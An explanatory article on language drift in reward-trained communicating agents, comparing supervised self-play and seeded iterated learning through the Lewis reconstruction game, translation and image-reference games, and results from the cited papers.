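# Seeded iterated learning and supervised self-play as remedies for language drift

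## What is language drift, and how is it measured?

Language drift is a change in an agent's language away from human usage while the agent trains for task reward. The agent is a neural network that produces text. Its developers first train it to imitate human writing. They then train it on a task that requires communication, such as describing a picture so that a partner can pick it out, and reward it each time the task succeeds. The agent usually gets better at the task, but its messages often become less grammatical, use familiar words in new senses, and become hard for people to follow.

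Two methods from 2020, supervised self-play and seeded iterated learning, aim to preserve gains in task performance while preventing language drift. They were tested on small models, but in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) find the same problem in the reasoning text of current large language models.

### From human text to self-play

Training begins with human text. At each position the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the word that the human writer actually used. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. On a given text it equals the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

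NLL = −Σ log p(wordᵢ | the words before it, the context)

The context is what the text responds to, such as an image or a French sentence. If the network assigns probability 0.5 to the first word of a two-word sentence and 0.25 to the second, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If it assigned probability 1 to both words, the NLL would be 0, so a low NLL means that the network gave the text a high probability. The corpus may be specific to the task or generic, according to *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), as long as it gives the agents a reasonable starting point. The network at the end of this stage is the pretrained model.

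Pretrained models write well, but what they write often does little to accomplish the task. Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, trained one to play GuessWhat?!, a game in which a questioner asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret object in a picture. In one game, the model asked "Is it a ball?" four times in a row and got the answer "no" each time.

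The natural next step is to reward success. People would be the best partners for this stage, but it takes far more games than people could feasibly play, so the usual partner is a second network. In self-play, agents train on the reward they earn by playing only with each other.

The simplest games of this sort have one sender and one receiver and last a single turn. The sender s sees an observation o and sends a message m = s(o). The receiver r reads it and takes an action a = r(m). Both then get the same reward, R(o, a). In some versions the receiver picks the target from among distractors, and in others it reconstructs the target (Brandizzi, 2023, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a review of the field).

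### Why the reward does not protect human usage

The reward R(o, a) depends on the observation o and the action a, but not on the message m. Two agents that take the right action for an observation therefore earn the same reward whether they communicate in perfect English or in any other way.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyze semantic drift in a very small game. The sender sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The receiver then presses a button, and the pair scores if it presses red for a triangle or blue for a square. Two strategies earn the full reward. In one, the messages mean what they mean in English. In the other, the meanings are swapped, so the sender says "push blue" when it sees a triangle and the receiver presses red.

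Training can end with both agents following English or both inverting it. Let x be the probability that the sender chooses the message English calls for, and y the probability that the receiver takes a message in its English sense. The pair succeeds in either case, so the chance of success is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). The gradient on x is then proportional to y − ½, and the gradient on y to x − ½, so each agent moves toward English only if its partner is already more likely than not to be using it. As a result, the sum x + y moves away from 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that if the sum begins below 1, the receiver ends at y = 0 and inverts every message. Even a receiver that starts out favoring English, at y = 0.6, ends at 0 if its sender starts at x = 0.3.

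Each of these agents has one adjustable number, and a well-pretrained pair would begin comfortably above 1. But a real vocabulary has thousands of words, and the ones that agents learn badly in pretraining are presumably most at risk of drifting.

### Lost grammar and shifted meaning

Structural drift is the loss of grammar. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example, in which "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". The example refers to Strub and colleagues' GuessWhat?! experiment, where questions after reward training included "Is a glove ?" and "Is an umbrella ?". Those questions averaged 4.0 tokens (words or punctuation marks), against 7.1 for the pretrained model. Some of that shortening reflects better strategy, since the reward-trained questioner favoured simple questions about categories and positions. Strub and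 colleagues trained only the questioner on reward and kept the networks that answered and guessed fixed, so grammar can deteriorate even when the questioner's partner never changes.

Semantic drift is a change in what words mean. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one agent translate French into English and a second translate that English into German, with reward only for the German. One of their models used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose human translation contained "child", although nothing in its training data connected the two words. The German agent still correctly wrote "kind", German for "child". This is a private convention, a use of words shared by two jointly trained agents but not by human speakers.

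Researchers usually measure structural drift in natural language by the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the agent's messages under a separate language model that takes no part in the game. This measure detects broken grammar but is nearly insensitive to meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" but sends "democracy is a political system", which is flawless English. Measuring semantic drift requires checking the message against its intended content, for example with a human reference translation or a model that scores the message against the picture.

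Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, applied both kinds of measure and then replaced the receiver with human listeners. The receiver had to pick the described image out of two, so random guessing would succeed half the time. On the harder image pairs, a pretrained captioning model succeeded 77% of the time with its partner network and 78% with people. Further training on reward alone raised its success rate with the partner to 82% but lowered its success rate with people to 62%. The average log-probability of a message under the outside language model (the NLL with its sign reversed) fell from about −9 to −442, and a typical message began "it is camping camping" and continued similarly.

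They also found a subtler case, which they call pragmatic drift. A sender that could use only captions written by people sent "Mike has a hat" when the sentence was true of both images, and its partner still chose the right one. The two had come to attach an extra meaning to the sentence, which can't be detected by checking its grammar or literal truth.

### The Lewis reconstruction game

These measures are all proxies, because nobody can write down the correct use of English. Lu and colleagues therefore begin with a toy game in which the correct language is known exactly. The game derives from one that Lowe, Gupta and colleagues used in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (2020), which is a larger version of the signalling games in the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969).

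An object has five properties, and each property takes one of five values, which makes 3,125 possible objects. The vocabulary has 25 words, one for each value of each property. Words 1 to 5 name the values of the first property, words 6 to 10 those of the second, and so on up to words 21 to 25 for the fifth. The target language L, which stands in for human language, sends the object (o₁, o₂, o₃, o₄, o₅) as

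L(o) = (o₁, 5 + o₂, 10 + o₃, 15 + o₄, 20 + o₅)

so the object (3, 1, 4, 2, 5) becomes the message 3, 6, 14, 17, 25. The sender sees the object and emits five words; the receiver sees the words and has to recover the five values.

Two scores track the pair. With N test objects and p = 5 properties, and with 1{…} equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

Task score = (1 / Np) Σₒ Σᵢ 1{ r(s(o))ᵢ = oᵢ }

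Language score = (1 / Np) Σₒ Σᵢ 1{ s(o)ᵢ = L(o)ᵢ }

The task score is the share of property values the receiver gets right. The language score is the share of words the sender gets right, and it doesn't depend on the receiver.

Suppose both agents start out perfect and the sender then swaps the words for the first two values of the last property, saying 22 where the target language has 21 and vice versa. It now describes the object (3, 1, 4, 2, 1) as 3, 6, 14, 17, 22. If the receiver learns the swap, it still recovers every object, and the task score stays at 100%. The swap affects two of the last property's five values, and therefore 40% of objects. Each of their messages has one wrong word in five, so the language score is 100% − 40% × 1/5 = 92%.

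| What the sender does | What the receiver does | Task score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the target language | Follows the target language | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps words 21 and 22 | Learns the swap | 100% | 92% |
| Swaps words 21 and 22 | Still follows the target language | 92% | 92% |
| Says 21 for both values | Takes 21 to mean the first value | 96% | 96% |

The third row is roughly the position of a human who joins the game late. The fourth shows that drift lowers reward when it loses information by using one word for two values. A swap loses no information, so it doesn't lower reward. Swaps and longer shuffles within the five properties yield 120⁵ codes, about 25 billion, and all of them allow a perfect task score. Only one of these is the target language, and a code drawn at random from the others would have a language score of around 20%.

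This is close to what happens in training. Lu and colleagues tracked which word the sender chose for the value that word 22 should name. After pretraining, word 22 was the most probable choice, but word 21 gradually replaced it during self-play.

The agents pretrain on only 10 labelled objects, because with more they master the language and there is no drift to study. Another 30 objects are used for self-play, and the remaining 3,100 or so for testing. After pretraining, the task score and the language score are both about 65%. Self-play without a remedy for drift raises both, but the task score ends up higher. Drift in this game therefore appears as a gap between the two scores, because the agents succeed on some objects while using the wrong words.

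### How a gradient passes through a word

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the result. This calculation doesn't work through a message made of words. A small change in the sender's parameters slightly shifts the probabilities of its words, but the word it picks either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so there is no gradient to follow.

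One way around this is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Lee and colleagues used. It samples messages and makes the rewarded words more probable. Its estimates are right on average but very noisy. Lu and colleagues, like Lowe and colleagues before them, use the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*.

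It works as follows. Take the log-probability of each word, add a random number g from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and pick the word with the largest total. This selects each word with exactly the probability the sender gave it. Then compute a soft version of the same choice, in which word i gets the weight

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where πᵢ is the word's probability and τ is a temperature setting. Say three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers come out as 0.2, 1.1 and 0.4. The second word wins. With τ = 1 the soft weights are 0.41, 0.51 and 0.08. The receiver gets the second word and nothing else, as it would in a real message. On the way back, the calculation proceeds as though the receiver had been given the blend, which does vary smoothly with the sender's parameters.

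This approximation makes the gradient estimate biased. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to a single word but makes the gradients noisier. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes straight-through estimators in general as somewhat biased but much less noisy than REINFORCE. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the underlying trick to a 2012 lecture by Hinton.

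In self-play, the sender learns only through the receiver's interpretation of its words, so the two can develop a private convention. Once the receiver has partly learned to interpret 22 as the first value, the gradient pushes the sender to say 22 for that value, and the next update strengthens the receiver's habit. Lu and colleagues call the unprotected baseline "Gumbel", after its gradient estimator, but Lee and colleagues also saw a lot of drift with REINFORCE. The estimator is therefore not the cause, and "plain self-play" is a better name for the baseline.

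### What a remedy has to do

A remedy has to raise the task score without lowering the language score. Plain self-play is enough to raise the task score, and freezing the sender after pretraining is enough to keep the language score unchanged. In the Lewis game, however, freezing the sender means that about a third of its words stay wrong and the receiver has to work from those messages.

Lowe and colleagues describe the goal as satisfying two constraints. The agents' final language should agree with the human examples and also earn a high reward. Ten labelled objects leave much of the language undetermined, and so does the reward, since 25 billion codes are equally good. Because the Lewis agents start at 65%, a good method there should raise both scores together, not just preserve the language it was given.

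## How does supervised self-play mix human examples with self-play?

Supervised self-play (S2P) keeps human examples in the training while the agents play. Lowe and colleagues define it as any language-learning algorithm that combines self-play updates, which raise the reward agents earn in a game, with supervised updates, which raise the probability they give to what experts said and did in the same game. The method therefore needs a game with a message channel and a reward, plus examples of experts playing that game in the target language.

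Researchers developed supervised self-play as much to reduce the cost of human data as to limit drift. Self-play lets agents practice at almost no cost, but it helps only if what they learn from each other still works with a person.

### What each signal rules out

A small game shows how agreement with the human examples and a high reward each narrow the set of languages that the other allows. An object has one property with ten possible values, and the sender has ten words. Each of the 10! = 3,628,800 one-to-one pairings of words with values earns the full reward.

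Suppose the human examples cover four of the ten words. An agent trained only on these examples might well use one word for several values, because they give no information about the other six words. The reward alone allows all 3.6 million codes, but the reward and the examples together allow only 6! = 720. If the examples cover eight words, two codes remain, and if they cover nine, only the target language remains, because the last word has to go with the last value. The agents could then learn the tenth word through self-play, even though no human example contained it.

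So the benefit of self-play depends on how much the human examples have already settled. With 720 codes left, self-play will give the agents a workable code for the six missing words, but a code picked at random from the 720 gets only one of those words right on average. The count also assumes that the agents retain what the examples taught them during self-play, which turns out to be the hard part.

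### Mixing before the method had a name

Researchers had been combining human examples with self-play for several years, in very different proportions. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, took the idea from AlphaGo, which learned Go from both human games and games against itself. Their sender saw two photographs and sent a single word to tell the receiver which was the target. At each step, the sender was equally likely to play this game or to train on naming the object in a photograph.

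The sender and receiver still learned to play the game perfectly. In test games where the target had one of the taught names, the sender used exactly that name 47% of the time, against 1% by chance. In the other 53% it used another word, and the receiver still chose correctly, because a word only has to distinguish two pictures. In a follow-up with new photographs, most of which showed none of the named objects, people took the receiver's place and picked the right picture 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. For example, the sender called a stretch of sea "dolphin", and all ten people who saw that pair of pictures chose correctly. The follow-up used only pairs that the network receiver had already got right, so 68% is probably a slight overestimate.

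Havrylov and Titov (2017) pointed out in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* that a sender trained with only a general model of English can match the statistics of the language and still use "red" for something that isn't red. They suggested also training the sender on labelled examples by having it caption images, which ties words to what they describe.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) pretrained agents on 5,808 dialogues in which two people negotiated how to divide some books, hats and balls. They then trained one agent on the value of the deals it got, making one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates. They kept the agent's partner fixed at its pretrained state because updating both agents made their language diverge from human usage.

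Even so, the reward-trained agent's perplexity on human test dialogues rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per word, so the human dialogues had become less probable under the model. Lewis and colleagues note that this need not mean worse English, since an agent that bargains differently will also find human offers less likely. The agent's average score against the pretrained model rose from 5.4 to 7.1 points out of 10, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. People often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent, and training with the simulated partner had not prepared the agent for this.

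Wei, Le and colleagues (2018), in *AirDialogue*, used much more human data. They collected about 400,000 conversations between a customer and a flight-booking agent. During self-play, they took three supervised steps for each reward step to keep the language from "degenerating into binary bits". The booking score rose from 0.14 to 0.22, compared with 0.94 for people. Wei and colleagues report that the language stayed at a similar level, but its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human reference on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 23.15 to 18.84.

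In *Seeded self-play for language learning* (2019), Gupta, Lowe and colleagues alternated imitation and self-play on a schedule to produce a varied population of agents. They then used this population to train another agent to learn unfamiliar languages quickly. In an object-description game, this agent needed 20 examples of a new language to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 60 for an agent trained with hand-coded speakers and 150 for an untrained network.

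### Alternating updates and a summed loss

The abbreviation S2P comes from that last paper, where it stands for "seeded self-play". Lowe and colleagues kept the letters but changed the words to "supervised self-play", while Lu and colleagues expand them as "Supervised-2-selfPlay". More importantly, the papers use the name for two different procedures.

For Lowe and colleagues, S2P is a schedule. Each update is either a self-play update or a supervised one, and the algorithm decides which comes when. For Lu and colleagues, S2P is a single loss, and every update lowers both parts of it at once:

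L = L_interactive + α · L_human

L_interactive falls as the agents do better at the game. L_human is the cross-entropy loss on the human examples, and α is a positive number that sets the weight of that loss. Lu and colleagues use α = 1 by default. In their 2020 image-description experiments, Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a summed loss of this form, with a weight of 0.1 or 1 on the captioning loss.

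The two procedures are close relatives. Suppose a schedule makes l self-play updates with learning rate a, then m supervised updates with learning rate b. If the updates are small, the parameters end up moving by about

−(l · a · ∇L_interactive + m · b · ∇L_human)

which is the direction that the summed loss would give with α = mb/(la). This makes it possible to compare the earlier recipes, at least roughly. Equal switching between game and naming corresponds to α = 1, and three supervised steps per reward step to α = 3, if both kinds of step use the same learning rate. The negotiation recipe looks like 1/4, but Lewis and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5 for supervised updates and 0.1 for reward updates, so it comes to 0.5/(4 × 0.1) = 1.25. Batch sizes and limits on gradient size also differed, so these figures are only a guide. They do suggest that human data carried at least as much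 weight as the game in all three cases.

The equivalence breaks down when a long run of self-play updates moves the agents far from the human examples before any supervised update corrects them. A summed loss avoids this, but its two gradients can point in opposite directions within the same update. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* links this conflict to a collapse in language quality late in training.

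### The six schedules

Lowe and colleagues compared six ways to order the updates. They call the agents speaker and listener; the table uses sender and receiver.

| Schedule | Label in the paper | Order of updates | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, then supervision | sp2sup | Self-play until the task score levels off, then human examples | Always learns |
| Supervision, then self-play | sup2sp | Human examples until performance on held-back examples levels off, then self-play | Always learns |
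| Random mixing | rand | Each update is supervised with probability q, otherwise self-play | Always learns |
| Fixed alternation | sched | Pretraining, then l self-play updates and m supervised updates, repeated | Always learns |
| Alternation, frozen sender | sched_frz | Same as fixed alternation | Stays fixed after pretraining |
| Alternation, randomly frozen sender | sched_rand_frz | Same as fixed alternation | Stays fixed with probability r, otherwise learns |

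They set q to 0.75 and r to 0.5, and tried alternating 30 to 50 self-play updates with up to 70 supervised updates.

Lu and colleagues treat supervision followed by self-play as the unprotected baseline, which the previous section called plain self-play. It counts as S2P under the broad 2020 definition because it includes both kinds of update. In most later work, and from here on, S2P means training that keeps using human examples during self-play.

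Lowe and colleagues describe the negotiation experiments of Lewis and colleagues as freezing the speaker during self-play, and they based the frozen-sender schedule on them. Lewis and colleagues actually froze the partner and let the learning agent's own language change. Freezing the sender prevents its messages from drifting, so only the receiver learns from the game. When the partner is frozen instead, the learner's messages can drift, but only in directions that a pretrained partner responds to. The frozen-sender schedule did poorly in self-play, so Lowe and colleagues added a version that freezes the sender at random.

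### Two games and a test of comprehension

The first of their two games is object reconstruction, a larger version of the Lewis game that Lu and colleagues used. Each object has six properties with ten possible values each, which makes a million possible objects. The sender describes the object in six words from a vocabulary of 60, and the receiver has to recover all six values. The target language has one word for each value.

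In the second game, the sender sees a photograph and writes an English message of up to 15 words. The receiver has to pick that photograph out from among nine distractors, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The human examples are captions from the photograph collections MS COCO and Flickr30k, and the main comparisons use 1,000 or 10,000 captions. The vocabulary has only 100 words, so the agents learn a heavily reduced English. Every other word becomes an "unknown" marker, and Lowe and colleagues dropped captions in which such markers made up more than 30%.

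In both games, the score is the trained receiver's success when it plays with an expert that uses the target language, on inputs unseen in training. This tests comprehension, so a receiver could score well even if its own partner's messages had become unreadable. The language score of Lu and colleagues, in contrast, measures only the sender's messages. Lowe and colleagues say their approach could also train a sender, but they leave this to future work. Their results are therefore evidence of how well agents learn to understand the target language, and only indirectly of how well they preserve it in their own messages.

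In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020), agents practise with a partner in only one role, for example as speaker, and then play both roles with themselves. When tested in the other role, they sometimes match or exceed agents that trained in it directly.

### Why human examples should come first

Lowe and colleagues first tested when the agents should see the human examples. They gave the agents some examples at the start, kept the rest for supervised training after self-play, and varied the split. In the object game, they counted how many examples in total the receiver needed to reach 95% accuracy with the expert. In the image game, they fixed the total at 10,000 and measured accuracy. In both games, using every example at the start gave the best result.

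Some research on emergent communication proposed the opposite order, in which agents first invent a language and then learn to translate it into a human one. The paper gives three reasons why this order does worse.

Inventing a language is difficult because a new sender's messages carry no information, so the receiver's best response is to ignore them. As long as the receiver ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative. Neither agent can do better by changing on its own, so this is a Nash equilibrium, which game theorists call the babbling equilibrium. Agents that have already learned some human language start outside this equilibrium.

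Agents that do escape it usually develop a language unlike the human one. In the object game, S2P did better than supervised learning alone only once the agents had seen at least 17 examples before self-play. No learner could manage with fewer than nine, the minimum needed to show all but one of the ten values of each property. In the image game, Lowe and colleagues trained populations of 50 agents that started from either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, then distilled each population into a single agent. Both distilled agents understood members of their own population that they had not met, but the one from the 10,000-caption population did significantly better with the English expert. This comparison varies the amount of human data and not its order, so it only partly supports the reason, but it does show that agents can understand one another while their language still differs from English.

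The third reason applies even if the invented languages have the right structure. Lowe and colleagues used a program to generate 50 artificial languages for the object game. Each had the same structure as the target language but assigned words to values at random and had its own word order. They distilled an agent from these languages and fine-tuned it on examples of the target language. This agent needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as one distilled from 50 agents that had seen examples of the target language before self-play.

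The ten-word game from earlier illustrates the cause. Suppose that after self-play the receiver takes word 7 to mean value 1 and word 1 to mean value 5. A human example then teaches it that word 1 means value 1, but the supervised update leaves the other words unchanged. Now words 1 and 7 both mean value 1 and no word means value 5, so the code fits the example but no longer solves the game. If training starts with the human examples, this conflict need not arise, because everything in them is also a good way to play. Self-play can then fill in the missing words without undoing the ones the agents already know.

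Lowe and colleagues add that a cleverer learner could overcome the problem. If it noticed that every invented language gives each value its own word, it could treat this as a rule and use a few human examples to work out the rest. The fine-tuning methods of the time did not do this.

### Why they should also come back

The simplest schedule uses all the human examples first and self-play afterwards. In the image game it did much worse than the others, although the evidence above suggests it should be the best.

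In the first experiment, agents did better when they saw an example early than when it was held back until after self-play. In the image comparison, they did better when they saw the examples again. Fixed alternation allows both, because it pretrains on all the human data and then keeps returning to it.

The claim that self-play only fills in gaps is therefore a simplification. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that self-play updates can undo some of what the agents learned from the examples, which is why they alternate them with supervised updates. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a code with two words swapped scores just as well. Lowe and colleagues don't establish why the damage was so much worse with images. One plausible explanation is that a caption fixes the meaning of its words far more loosely than a code with exactly one word per value, which leaves self-play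 more room to change those meanings.

Under fixed alternation between self-play and supervised updates, a plot of the receiver's success in self-play against its success with the target language zigzagged over the course of training. Success with the target language usually fell after each run of self-play updates. It recovered after the next supervised run and rose over training as a whole.

They interpret self-play as a regulariser, an extra training demand that keeps a network from fitting its examples too closely. S2P is usually described the other way round, with the human examples restraining self-play. Both descriptions fit the algorithm. The first is more natural when the goal is to learn a language from few examples, and the second when the goal is to keep a language intact while learning a task. Fixed alternation did better than supervised learning alone with both 1,000 and 10,000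 captions, which supports the view that self-play adds something. But the claim that it helps by regularising is an interpretation of the curve, and the experiments don't test it against other explanations.

The schedules that kept returning to the human data performed similarly. Freezing the sender helped slightly, which Lowe and colleagues attribute to less drift during each run of self-play, but they doubt the ranking would hold in another domain. Their doubt seems reasonable, since their games last a single turn and their agents had no pretraining on large bodies of general text. The safer conclusion is that agents need to keep seeing the human examples, and that the exact schedule matters much less.

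### Fifty agents instead of one

Agents trained on the same examples with the same schedule still develop different languages. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents on the image game from different random starting points, each with the same 10,000 captions. The agents often disagreed about the same image, and they did slightly better with their training partner than with the others. The two constraints had therefore allowed each pair to develop a private convention.

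Population-based S2P uses this disagreement. It trains the 50 agents separately and then trains a single student to reproduce their predictions, a technique called policy distillation. In the image game, the student did significantly better with the English expert than an agent from ordinary S2P, presumably because quirks that differ from pair to pair tend to cancel out, while what all the agents learned from the captions remains. But averaging many networks also reduces errors unrelated to conventions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

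A majority vote of all 50 agents performed significantly better than the student distilled from them, but it requires running 50 networks for every decision. Distillation therefore loses some of the agents' combined performance, and Lowe and colleagues conclude that a better way to combine the agents could improve on their student.

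## How does seeded iterated learning work?

Seeded iterated learning (SIL) uses no human examples after pretraining. To protect the language, it trains a temporary copy of the agent on the game's reward, trains the original agent to imitate the copy's messages, and then discards the copy. The original agent's sender never receives a gradient from the reward, so the game can change its language only through the messages it imitates.

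Lu and colleagues adapted the method from iterated learning, a model of how a language changes as each learner picks it up from the one before. "Seeded" means the chain of learners begins with an agent trained on human text.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with a pretrained sender and a pretrained receiver, which become the first student pair. It also needs the game and a set of training scenarios, such as objects to describe.

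1. Copy the student sender and the student receiver. The copies are the teacher pair.
2. Train the teacher pair on the game for k₁ steps. Both agents learn from the reward, exactly as in plain self-play.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for the training scenarios by greedy sampling, which means taking the most probable word at each position.
4. Train the student sender on these messages for k₂ steps, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. The teacher's messages take the place of human ones.
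5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on the game for k₂′ steps, so that it learns to act on the student's messages.
6. Discard the teacher pair and go back to step 1 with the updated student pair.

The teacher pair therefore trains only on the game loss and the student sender only on a cross-entropy loss on the teacher's messages, whereas an S2P agent trains on both kinds of loss. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* describes this as a core difference between the methods, because the SIL student "never experiences an interactive loss". That is strictly true only of the student sender. The student receiver does train on the reward in step 5, but the sender is frozen then, so the receiver can only adapt to the messages, not shift them toward a private convention.

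Step 5 is necessary because neither existing receiver is adapted to the new sender. The student receiver learned to interpret the previous generation's sender, and the teacher receiver has trained for k₁ steps with a sender whose language may have drifted.

Greedy sampling in step 3 can keep the teacher's drift from passing to the student. Suppose that, for the value that word 22 should name, the student gives word 22 a probability of 0.70 and word 21 a probability of 0.25. After k₁ steps of play, the teacher has drifted to 0.55 and 0.40. Word 22 is still the most probable, so every label is 22, and imitation raises the student's probability for it above 0.70. If the labels were drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, 40% of them would be 21, and the student would drift with the teacher.

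Greedy labels stop protecting the student once the teacher gives a wrong word the highest probability. If the teacher assigns 0.50 to the wrong word, 21, and 0.45 to the right word, 22, every label is 21, and the student learns it as firmly as it would have learned 22. Greedy labels therefore remove small changes in the teacher's language but pass on large ones in full.

The number of steps in each phase differs a lot between the two games Lu and colleagues used to test the method, the Lewis game and Lee and colleagues' translation game.

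| Setting for SIL | Lewis game | Translation game |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher pair plays the game (k₁) | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps |
| Student sender imitates (k₂) | 400 steps | 200 steps |
| Student receiver adapts (k₂′) | 400 steps | 300 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 |

In the translation game, only 200 of the 4,500 steps in a generation (about 4%) change the sender kept for the next generation. In the Lewis game the share is 22%. The teacher there labels the same 30 objects it plays with, and greedy sampling always gives the same message for the same object, so the student sees at most 30 different object-message pairs per generation. The limit on how much of the teacher's language a student can absorb is called the learning bottleneck, and Lu and colleagues intended it to filter out drift.

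### Where each student starts

The same student carries over from one generation to the next, rather than being replaced by an untrained network or a new copy of the pretrained model. Early descriptions may have contributed to confusion on this point. An early abstract of the work, *Countering Language Drift with Neural Iterated Learning*, describes "periodically replacing" the agents with new ones, and the published abstract calls the teacher "newly generated".

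In SIL, only the first student comes directly from pretraining on human data. Each later generation starts from the student that the previous generation produced, rather than from the original, and copies that student to make its teacher. The student's weights therefore carry the human language from one generation to the next.

Research on how languages emerge among neural agents usually starts each student from random weights. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) describes the standard loop, in which agents first train on a task and a newly initialised agent then learns the resulting language from its predecessor. The new learner has no habits of its own, which suits the study of what sort of language emerges, but it also has no preference for human language. Lu and colleagues describe random weights as a uniform prior over languages,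 meaning that the learner favors no language before it sees any data. They wanted a prior that favors natural language, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that a chain of ordinary iterated learners ends up with a language that doesn't depend on the one it started from.

One way to get such a prior is to start every student from the pretrained model. This would give each generation the same knowledge of human language and prevent damage to the weights from building up. Lu and colleagues tried it and found that the task score soon stopped improving. They give no figures or explanation, but the algorithm suggests a reason. Each new student keeps only what it can recover of earlier students' learning by imitating the current teacher's messages for k₂ steps. The next teacher starts from that student, so each generation has to relearn much the same things, and progress stops at about the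 point where one short round of imitation can't pass on any more.

Researchers still choose this starting point when they want to isolate the effect of the data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained the language models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, using text from the previous generation each time. They began each round from the same base model so that every learner had the same prior and any decline could come only from the text. When they used all the generated text without filtering, a score for how consistently similar meanings took similar sentence forms peaked at 0.47 at generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Their models had no game to play, so this isn't a test of SIL with resets, but it does show that returning to a good starting model doesn't protect a language if the damage is passed on through the training messages.

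As a compromise, Lu and colleagues start each student from the previous one. Task gains accumulate because each student adds to what earlier students learned, but errors can accumulate too. If a wrong word gets into the labels and the student learns it, the next teacher starts with that error, and no later step uses human examples to correct it.

The same choice comes up in current work on distillation. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) describes a method that first adapts the teacher to the partial answers the student tends to write, then trains the student on that teacher. In a second round, both models continued training without being reset to their original weights, and the student's average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 35.30% to 36.57%, with a gain on each. This is evidence that a student can keep improving across rounds without a reset, but it doesn't show that a reset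 would have been worse, because the experiment didn't include a run with a reset and the second round used additional compute.

### The test in the Lewis game

Lu and colleagues first tested SIL on the Lewis reconstruction game, with 10 labelled objects for pretraining, 30 for play, and about 3,100 held out for testing. Both scores started at about 65%.

Each of the 25 property values has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of appearing in none of the ten pretraining objects, so on average two to three words never come up in pretraining. That is too few to explain why a third of the words are wrong. Most of the errors probably arise because the network can't tell from ten examples which property each word depends on. If the only two objects with the value 3 for the first property also share a value for the fourth, the network can't determine which of the two values the word names.

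The networks were simple, with two layers of 200 units and no nonlinear function between them, although Lu and colleagues report similar scores with one. They compared SIL with three alternatives:

| Method | Sender and receiver start from | Human examples during play | Result on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Pretrained model | None | Task score ends above language score |
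| S2P | Pretrained model | The 10 labelled objects | Below SIL on both scores; language score unstable late in training |
| Training from scratch | Random weights | None | Task score slightly below plain self-play; language score near zero |
| SIL | Pretrained model | None | Highest task score and highest language score |

Plain self-play, S2P and SIL all reached a task score of 100% on the 30 objects they played with, so the differences appear only on objects the agents had never seen. A perfect score on so few objects is not very demanding, because any given four of the five properties are enough to distinguish 30 randomly drawn objects in a little over half of cases. The receiver can then work out the fifth property from the other four, even if the word for it is wrong or ambiguous. This no longer works on a new combination of properties, where the receiver needs a word that reliably names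 each value.

Agents trained from scratch on the reward alone had a language score close to zero, because nothing told them which words the target language uses. A sender that picks each word at random from the 25 available would match the target about 4% of the time. Lu and colleagues also plotted which words the sender used for each value, and found that the language invented from scratch reused the same words for different values. The agents trained from scratch also had a slightly lower task score, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining helps agents generalize as well as keep their language.

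Lu and colleagues suggest that S2P's language score becomes unstable late in training because the agents overfit the ten labelled objects, which S2P keeps showing them throughout. If so, the instability may come more from the size of the dataset than from the method, and a game with ten human examples isn't a fair guide to how S2P does with thousands.

Surprisingly, SIL raised the language score even though the agents see no human examples after the first ten. This is partly because the pretrained sender was already right more often than not. If it uses word 22 for most objects that should have it and other words for the rest, a student trained on those messages may learn the common pattern and apply it to all of them. The reward also helps, because a sender that uses one word for two values loses points until it finds a second word, and the unused word is often the correct one.

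Lu and colleagues trained SIL with a learning rate of 0.0001 and the baselines with 0.001. A lower rate could reduce drift by itself, because the agents move less far from the pretrained model in the same number of steps. However, Lu and colleagues chose the higher rate for the baselines because it improved their task and language scores, so the difference seems to have favored the baselines.

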